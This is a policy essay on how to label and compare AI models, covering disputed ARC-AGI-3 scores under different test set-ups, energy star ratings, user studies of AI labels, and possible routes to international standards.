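| Reasoning effort for that score | max | high |
| Cost of the run | $26,098 | $18,817 |

The standard set-up gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up uses memory features from the model's developer, which keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the older parts of the conversation when it gets long.

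OpenAI had made the case for these features in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the benchmark's official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Turning on the two memory settings that OpenAI uses in its own products raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth.

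OpenAI argues that a test always measures the set-up along with the model, so testers should use the set-up customers get. ARC Prize answered that a standardized approach without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. Dyson and the European Commission had much the same dispute over vacuum cleaners, where the more repeatable test was less realistic. ARC Prize has since chosen to publish results from both set-ups, each clearly marked.

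Publishing both doesn't settle which one goes at the top of a label. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page, gives the 99.9% in its opening paragraphs. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the same model scored 62.7% with the test's own software. The choice also changes the distance between companies, as newer results from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, show when set beside the older ones:

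| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | none given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | none given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | none given |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Google's Gemini 4 Argon by about 20 points in the standard set-up and by 2.5 points in the adapted one. Claude Fable 5.2 beats both in the standard set-up, so Anthropic and OpenAI would prefer different results at the top of the disclosure.

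Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks, matters almost as much. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at the highest effort and 17.5% at low effort. With reasoning turned off, it scored 35.2%, twice its low-effort score. In the adapted set-up, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six effort levels. A panel that left out this setting could make the same model look very weak or like the best on the market.

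The budget is hard to standardize. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, but all twelve published runs of GPT-6 Astra cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791. In the standard set-up, the run at the highest effort cost the least and the run without reasoning cost the most, possibly because a model that thinks longer wastes fewer moves. A strict cap could therefore cut off weaker settings before the strongest one and change the results in ways that nobody can calculate from the published scores. ARC Prize also uses a single run rather than an average of several, so a difference of one or two points between models may be luck.

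Panels also need reference values. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve every game, but wasted moves lower the score, and OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. If a model scored 70%, a label that gave the human score as 100% would suggest that the model was well below people, while one that gave it as 48% would suggest that the model was well above them.

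Even a perfect panel for ARC-AGI-3 would cover only puzzle games, and few customers buy a model for those. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) describes a broader index, which an independent testing firm compiles from several tests and publishes with the cost per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 on this index, the same as GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. A small firm would find both the score and the cost useful, much as a fridge buyer needs the energy label's kilowatt-hours as well as its letter grade.

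An index has the same problem as Nutri-Score, which uses a fixed formula that lets protein offset salt. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra led a test of scientific research work, while Claude Fable 5.2 led in factual knowledge. A laboratory that cares only about research work cannot see this difference in one combined number.

### A grade that lasts

A grade is the easiest form of disclosure to read and the hardest to maintain. Suppose a regulator had converted ARC-AGI-3 scores into grades from A to G in March 2026, with A for 90% or more, B from 75%, C from 60%, D from 45%, E from 30%, F from 15% and G for anything lower. This would have followed the EU's rule that no product should reach A when a scale is introduced.

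Every leading model would have been rated G that spring. On the standard set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol would still have been rated G in July, but by December Fable 5.2 would be rated B, GPT-6.2 Astra C and Gemini 4 Argon D. Those grades differ enough to be useful, but nobody could have relied on that in March. On the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra would have reached A less than six months after the test came out, whereas the EU hopes its energy scales will last at least ten years.

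A regulator also can't simply move the class limits, as it can for fridges. Fridges are still measured in kilowatt-hours after the limits move, but ARC Prize replaces the games themselves. Its policy is to release a new version roughly every year, partly because each test sends the private games to AI companies' servers and some could leak despite agreements not to keep them. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 is due in the first quarter of 2027 and will test whether models can come up with new ideas. A C on the old games would not be comparable to a C on the new ones.

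Energy use avoids part of this trouble because a watt-hour means the same thing every year. The AI Energy Score, a voluntary project, rates models from one to five stars. Paris Peace Forum's *AI Energy Star Ratings* (2025) describes the project's aim as a global efficiency standard inspired by the American Energy Star. Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, run the project with partners including Salesforce. Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* says the first public ranking covered 166 models on 10 tasks, such as writing text, summarizing and generating images. The project tests open models automatically. Companies with closed models can run the test inside a sealed software container, so they don't have to hand over the model.

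The stars are relative to the other models in the same ranking. Hugging Face explains that it divides the range of energy use for a task into five equal sections, with five stars for the lowest, but then refers to the lowest 20% of models, which is a different method. Suppose ten models use 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 20 and 51 watt-hours on a task. If Hugging Face divides the energy range, each section is 10 watt-hours wide and the model that uses 10 gets five stars, along with seven others. If it divides the list of models, two models share each rating and the same model gets two stars.

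Adding a model can also change the ratings of existing models that have stayed the same. If someone added a model that used 301 watt-hours, each section of the range would widen to 60 watt-hours, and the model that uses 51 would go from one star to five. Hugging Face warns readers to check the date of the ranking for this reason. The European scale has fixed limits, so a fridge keeps its class until officials reset the scale.

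The project also measures only the energy used by the graphics processors that run the models, and it splits text models into three classes by size. Five stars for a small model means it uses less energy than other small models, but it may still waste energy if it often fails. A model that uses 1 watt-hour per attempt and succeeds one time in five takes an average of 5 watt-hours per success, while one that uses 3 watt-hours and succeeds nine times in ten takes about 3.3.

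Energy use also depends on how a model is set up. Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025) reports on a later study by the project, which found that models that reason before answering used far more power than models without this ability or with it turned off. The same model could therefore deserve two ratings, depending on whether the customer turns reasoning on.

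### What trials of AI labels have found

The Dataset Nutrition Label began as a single short label for everyone, but its second version dropped that approach. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman et al., 2022) reports that people who worked with data said a static label could not suit every use of a dataset. They usually had a purpose in mind and wanted to know about problems that affected it.

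The second version is an interactive web page where a user picks a purpose and a type of prediction. The page then shows warnings for that combination, coloured by whether a remedy is known. A general-purpose model has even more uses than a dataset, so the same objection applies more strongly to a single sheet about GPT-6.2 Astra.

The team also ran into two difficulties that model labels would share. A label goes out of date when its dataset changes, so each label now carries a date. Outsiders can label a proprietary dataset only if the company that owns it lets them see it.

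The best evidence that a short AI disclosure can help people comes from labels for one specific use. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) presents a one-page card that lists an AI system's purpose, benefits, risks, data, accuracy and a contact for problems. The researchers tested it on 235 Americans: 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Each person wrote two emails for or against an AI system in a supermarket, one using the card and the other using a full report. The systems were face recognition at the checkout and number-plate reading in the car park.

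Two of the researchers then rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. Emails written with the card averaged 3.33, compared with 2.12 for those written with the report. All three groups also finished sooner with the card. Members of the public took about five and a half minutes instead of six and a half, and 70% of them preferred the card. Some participants found it too simple, including a developer who suspected there was "something missing in the big picture."

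The ratings measured how specific and well argued an email was, not whether the writer had reached the right decision, so the study doesn't show that short cards lead to better choices about AI. The card also shows the system's risk class under the EU's AI Act in its top corner, high for the checkout and limited for the car park. A label for a general-purpose model would lack this advantage, because the law attaches these classes to particular uses.

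Grades without such a law behind them confuse people. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who work with or study AI, and showed them labels for two image-recognition models, styled after the EU energy label. The labels gave each model's energy use, accuracy, speed and robustness, and combined them into one grade. One interviewee compared using the labels to shopping for a washing machine. Most saw them as a quick way to compare models or explain them to customers.

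But the interviewees often misunderstood the combined grade, and one asked how much accuracy or power use counted towards it. One person thought "robustness" meant that the model rarely makes things up, when it meant resistance to deliberately distorted pictures. Several did not notice that the small icons were coloured until they saw the second label.

The interviewees were a small group, most had technical experience, and five had worked with the researchers before. Ordinary buyers would probably struggle more. Some interviewees wanted to set the weights themselves, which would suit an engineer with a clear task but would give different readers different grades for the same model.

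A label may also influence what people care about. When interviewees discussed the labels, they mentioned energy use as often as accuracy, although they had hardly mentioned energy when listing what they needed from AI. The people who decide what a label includes may therefore influence developers as well as inform buyers.

### Four routes to agreement

Somebody has to make these choices on behalf of many countries, and the older labels suggest four ways to go about it:

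| Route | Older example | Nearest AI effort |
|---|---|---|
| UN-style mandate with a deadline | GHS | Britain's proposed Manchester Compact |
| Voluntary text backed by trade law | Codex nutrition panel | ISO/IEC and ITU standards |
| One large market's rule, copied elsewhere | EU energy label | EU documentation form and AI icons |
| Industry specification written into law | IEC refrigerator test | C2PA metadata |

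A government mandate gives a project authority and a permanent committee, but the process is slow. The GHS appeared eleven years after governments asked for it, and most countries still had no GHS law in 2017. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI each replaced their September models within eleven weeks. Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to pursue the Manchester Compact, an agreement on human control of AI that would cover risk disclosure and independent checks. The G20 cannot make binding law, so it could help labeling most by instructing a technical body to write a classification by a fixed date, as the Rio summit did for chemicals.

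Voluntary standards are further along. ISO/IEC 12792 gives developers a common vocabulary for describing an AI system. The UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) works with ISO and the IEC on standards for checking whether media are authentic. A government that bases its rules on such a standard has some protection in a trade dispute, as it does with Codex standards.

That protection may be weaker for AI than for food. The WTO agreement that provides it covers goods, such as a car or a phone with a model inside. A customer who uses a model over the internet is arguably buying a service, and the WTO's rules on services rely much less on international standards.

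The OECD's reporting framework is also voluntary and is not backed by trade law. It grew out of a code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023. Companies answer the same questions about how they manage AI risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. Readers can find the same topics in each company's report, as they can in safety data sheets. But the answers mostly describe policies, so the framework is like a safety data sheet that has the sixteen headings but no toxicity figures.

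Copying a large market's rule can be quick because it requires no negotiation, but countries that copied the look of the EU energy label often set their own limits for each efficiency class. A government could copy the EU's AI icons in the same way, since they are free and easy to reproduce. The EU's documentation form for models would be harder to copy, because companies give much of the information only to regulators and business customers, and a foreign government would need the power to demand it. China is also large enough for other countries to adopt its rules, so copying could leave the world with two systems.

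The last route starts with engineers. Governments adopted the IEC's refrigerator test because it already worked and left them free to choose their own limits. California wrote its rule for platforms so that C2PA metadata can satisfy it. A law on model tests could also adopt an existing test. ARC Prize, which runs one, has many of the safeguards that Energy Star lacked before 2010. It keeps its test games private, bars staff and board members from decisions about companies in which they have an interest, and has a panel of outside academics review its methods. It lets developers display a badge only beside a verified score, and can withdraw a result and exclude a company that cheats.

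ARC Prize's testing rules suit a non-profit better than a regulator. It chooses which models to test and, for commercial services, requires revenue of more than $10 million a month. A start-up below that threshold could not get a legally required label. AI companies are among ARC Prize's donors. It discloses this and gives them no special access, but their rivals could still challenge a legal duty that depends on ARC Prize.

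A law would also have to say which version of the test counts. If legislators named ARC-AGI-3, the disclosure requirement would be obsolete within months. If they named "the current version", a private organization could change what the law requires by publishing new games.

Fischer and colleagues' interviewees had the same difficulty with who should issue AI labels. Many wanted a central, official and independent body but struggled to name one. Nearly half worried that an authority could be biased, bribed or tricked. Others preferred an open method that anybody could run and check.

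### Waiting, or fixing the tests first

There are good reasons to wait. A standards committee picking a test in early 2026 might well have chosen one that GPT-6 Astra finished in September. A bad scale is also hard to withdraw. The EU added its plus classes for all products in 2010 and did not remove the first of them until 2021. If a label gave a model a reassuring grade that no longer meant anything, hospitals and schools might rely on it for years. Meanwhile, developers can keep improving the long cards, which are useful to professionals even without a common classification.

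But companies and governments will keep developing their own systems in the meantime, and each year gives them more to lose from a common one. By the time Codex turned to front-of-pack labels, five countries had schemes to defend, and it could agree only on principles that fitted all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic already use their own danger classes in their release decisions, and California has its own threshold for which models the law covers.

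Fixing test methods first would avoid the hardest arguments, because countries and companies could agree on how to measure a model and still disagree about which results are acceptable. The first step could be smaller still, a compulsory record of the conditions behind every published score. It could be a single page with these lines:

- the exact model version and the date of the test
- the name and version of the test, and whether its questions are private
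- the set-up, including memory features, tools and safeguards
- the reasoning effort, the budget and the actual cost
- the number of runs and the spread of their results
- who ran the test and who graded the answers
- any known overlap between the questions and the training data

The ARC-AGI-3 dispute shows why recording test conditions would be worthwhile. ARC Prize and OpenAI never agreed on the right set-up, but once ARC Prize published both scores with their conditions, readers could see what caused the gap between the scores. The same record would explain part of the uncertainty in the medical test from the last round of cards, for which Anthropic named its grader and OpenAI did not.

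A record of conditions helps professionals but does almost nothing for the public, and a company could fill it in truthfully while selling a dangerous model. Agreement on tests also doesn't guarantee agreement on thresholds, since countries that use the same refrigerator test set different energy classes.

Hacking is the strongest reason to go beyond standard test conditions, since an attack could do serious harm long before a committee agreed on the perfect measure. Governments that want a danger class sooner could adopt a rough one that lapses after a year unless officials renew it against current tests. Manufacturers defended the plus classes on energy labels because they already had them, and AI developers would have less to defend if a class expired by default.
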